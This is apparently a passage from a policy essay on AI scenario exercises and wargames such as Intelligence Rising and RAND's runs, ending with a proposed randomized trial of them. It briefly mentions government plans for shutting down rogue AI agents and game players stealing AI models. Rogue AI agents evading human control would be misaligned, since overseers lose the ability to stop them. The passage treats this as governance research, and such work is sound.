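| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
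| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and seven of those were principals. Recruiting seven principals is an achievement for a research institute, but the counts combine people in office with people who have left, and a former deputy secretary can't order an agency to write a plan. The participants' backgrounds also differed greatly between runs. Everyone in the fourth had government experience, while 11 of the 12 in the third were analysts. An idea that comes up in all four runs may be robust, or it may be common among people who study AI policy.

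Role play also has players make decisions that differ from those in their own jobs. An engineer at an AI company who plays the President for an afternoon may come to understand the President's problems, but the engineer's own decisions are about testing and security. Players in Intelligence Rising frequently steal one another's AI models, and teams that neglected security often learn near the end that their earlier successes may have been wasted. A head of security at an AI company could apply that lesson immediately, whereas a student would first need a relevant job.

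We don't know whether confident leaders of successful AI companies would respond as other players do. The transport experts' most certain judgments changed least, but that may be because they were already near the top of the scale. The business game is more concerning, because scenarios did less to change the strategy of players who had been very successful. González and Heracleous, whose NASA study Chermack and colleagues summarize, advise leaders to look for three obstacles before they begin: attachment to a strategy that used to work, biases in the organization's culture, and the distribution of power. All three could easily be present at a company whose founders still run it.

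Even people with less at stake resist some scenarios. Players of Intelligence Rising often rejected the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may reflect either a realistic view of markets or a failure of imagination. If a chief executive dismissed a scenario about the company's own failure, a facilitator would have similar difficulty telling whether the executive was right or just stubborn.

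Organizations often fail to act on the lessons of an exercise, as Britain did with some of its pandemic lessons, but follow-through is at least easy to check. RAND could count how many proposals from its own exercises the government has carried out. For the Robot Insurgency runs, it could ask each year whether the government has a written plan for shutting down rogue AI agents, who is in charge of it, and when they last practised it. One poor result wouldn't prove that the exercises were useless, since the government might have other priorities, but repeated poor results would be a reason to change how the exercises are run.

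### How AI could help or hinder

Fast feedback might make scenario exercises work better for AI than for ports. The transport experts were judging investments over 30 years, and most will have retired before anyone knows whether they were right. Someone who forecasts what AI will be able to do next year can check the forecast then. A company could hold an exercise every six months, score the forecasts from the last one, and find out which staff tend to be surprised.

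But this feedback covers ordinary progress better than rare disasters. Suppose a company skips a safety test before each of six releases, and each time this creates a 5 percent chance of a serious accident. There is a 74 percent chance (0.95⁶) that no accident happens, and the company may then conclude that the test was unnecessary. Scenarios could be most valuable here, because they let people think about an accident before having one. But because such accidents are rare, experience will rarely show whether the scenarios were any good.

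It could also help that few people make the most important decisions at an AI company. At the imaginary port, the board, a minister, the council and an environment agency all had a say in the terminal. At an AI company, a dozen people might include everyone who decides whether to release a new model, so one workshop could reach them all. But one powerful person can then make the exercise pointless, as the chief executive's opposition helped to do at the engine-electronics company Alpha-a.

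Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to scenario exercises changing what AI labs do. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model, each release has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster, and three more months of testing would cut that to 2 percent. The chance of at least one disaster is about 7.8 percent if neither company waits, 5.9 percent if one does, and 4.0 percent if both do. A company that waits alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay but removes only about a quarter of the total risk. Its leaders could leave a workshop convinced that testing matters and still release the model on schedule, especially if they think their rival is less careful.

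Players of Intelligence Rising behaved in much this way. Many of them knew about AI safety, and in almost every game somebody argued for it. In nearly all the games, facilitators explicitly gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the choice to delay, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. If the choice came up in 40 games and teams decided independently, a true rate of delay above about 7 percent would be unlikely.

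Real executives could be more cautious than the players, since they would have to live with a real disaster, or less cautious, since caution would lose them real money. The result is still a reason to doubt that awareness of the risks is enough. Pauses did happen earlier in some games, before AI reached human level, and often led to better outcomes. So an exercise may do more good if it takes place well before a release and includes rival companies and the government, who could agree to wait together. The facilitators concluded that changing how AI is developed requires changing companies' and governments' incentives, and that information and lobbying aren't enough.

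Secrecy makes it harder to write good scenarios because outsiders don't know what companies' unreleased models can do. A company can use its private knowledge in its own scenarios, but then outsiders can't check whether it chose comfortable ones. Even well-informed designers can choose the wrong actors to include. Intelligence Rising had teams for large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but start-ups went on to produce many of the leading systems.

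Secrecy also hides successes. If AI exercises had already changed ten important decisions, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of becoming public, there would still be a 35 percent chance that the public had heard of none of them. The lack of public examples is therefore only modest evidence that the exercises don't influence decisions.

Commercial success may also make companies slower to change. If releasing one model after another is dangerous but hasn't yet caused losses, a company's record will keep supporting that strategy until something goes wrong.

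This suggests that AI exercises are more likely to help with preparations an organization can make alone, such as protecting its models from theft or writing an emergency plan, than with decisions that would put it behind a rival. Nobody has tested this prediction, but researchers could.

### A trial with AI teams

A useful trial would compare scenarios with another good use of the same time. Researchers could recruit teams that make or prepare real decisions about AI, such as security teams at AI companies, regulators' technical staff, government offices that handle cyberattacks, and advisers to legislators. They would take one team from each organization where possible, so that people in different groups don't discuss the exercises with each other.

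Before learning which group it is in, each team would list five decisions it expects to make in the coming year. A company's security team might have to decide how many employees can copy its most advanced model. A government office might have to decide whether to hire people who can investigate attacks by AI agents. For each decision, the team would write down its options, the one it currently favours, its reasons, and who can approve it. An independent organization would keep the records sealed. Phadnis and colleagues suggest looking at reasons because a scenario can change them without changing which option people favour.

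The researchers would then randomly assign the teams to three groups, each with a similar mix of organization types. The first group would spend half a day testing its five decisions against three contrasting AI futures. The second would spend half a day with a forecaster, who would present the same facts with probabilities and lead a discussion of the same five decisions. The third would have no session at first but could choose either one after twelve months, which should make recruitment easier because every team would be offered a session.

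The scenario teams could also help test the effect of a single storyline. Researchers could randomly choose which of the three futures each team studies first, and ask for the team's preferences before and after showing it the other two. They could then see how much the first story influenced those preferences and whether the other two reduced its influence.

At the end of that day, everyone in all three groups would estimate the chances that each of ten events would happen within a year, such as a government requiring safety tests before release. Researchers could score each answer by its squared error, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. This would show whether people's judgments had improved, which none of the published AI exercises can show.

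After three months, researchers would check whether each decision had a budget, a deadline and a person responsible for it. They would also ask team members what had influenced them, without mentioning the session, and count how many brought up the session themselves. After twelve months, researchers would remove any reference to the sessions from the papers for each decision, so that outside judges wouldn't know which group the team belonged to. The judges would then read the papers and say whether the decision was sound given what the team could have known. The decisions should include some where waiting is wise and others where delay is dangerous, so that caution alone doesn't look like success.

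The trial wouldn't have to be enormous. To detect a rise from 50 to 70 percent in the share of sound decisions, researchers would need about 34 teams in each group, assuming that a team's five decisions correlate at 0.2. If one team in five broke up or dropped out within the year, they would have to recruit 43 per group, or 129 across the three groups. The 86 half-day sessions, with ten people in each, would take about 3,400 hours of participants' time. That is two and a half times what RAND's first 52 runs took, and RAND has run many more since. This trial would probably miss a rise from 50 to only 60 percent, which would take a much larger trial to detect.

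The most informative comparison would be between the scenario teams and the briefing teams, and the researchers should name it as the main one in advance. If both groups did equally well, and better than the teams that waited, organizations could choose the cheaper session. If the scenario teams made better forecasts on the day of the session but no better decisions a year later, the problem would be a lack of authority or follow-through, which better scenarios wouldn't fix.

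The handful of companies with the most advanced models could supply only a few of the 129 teams, so the trial would provide less evidence about them than about everyone else. These companies could still keep their own sealed records. Before a company's next exercise, and again the day after, its leaders could each write down what evidence would make them delay a release, and for how long. A year later, an outside reviewer could compare both versions with what the company did when such evidence appeared.
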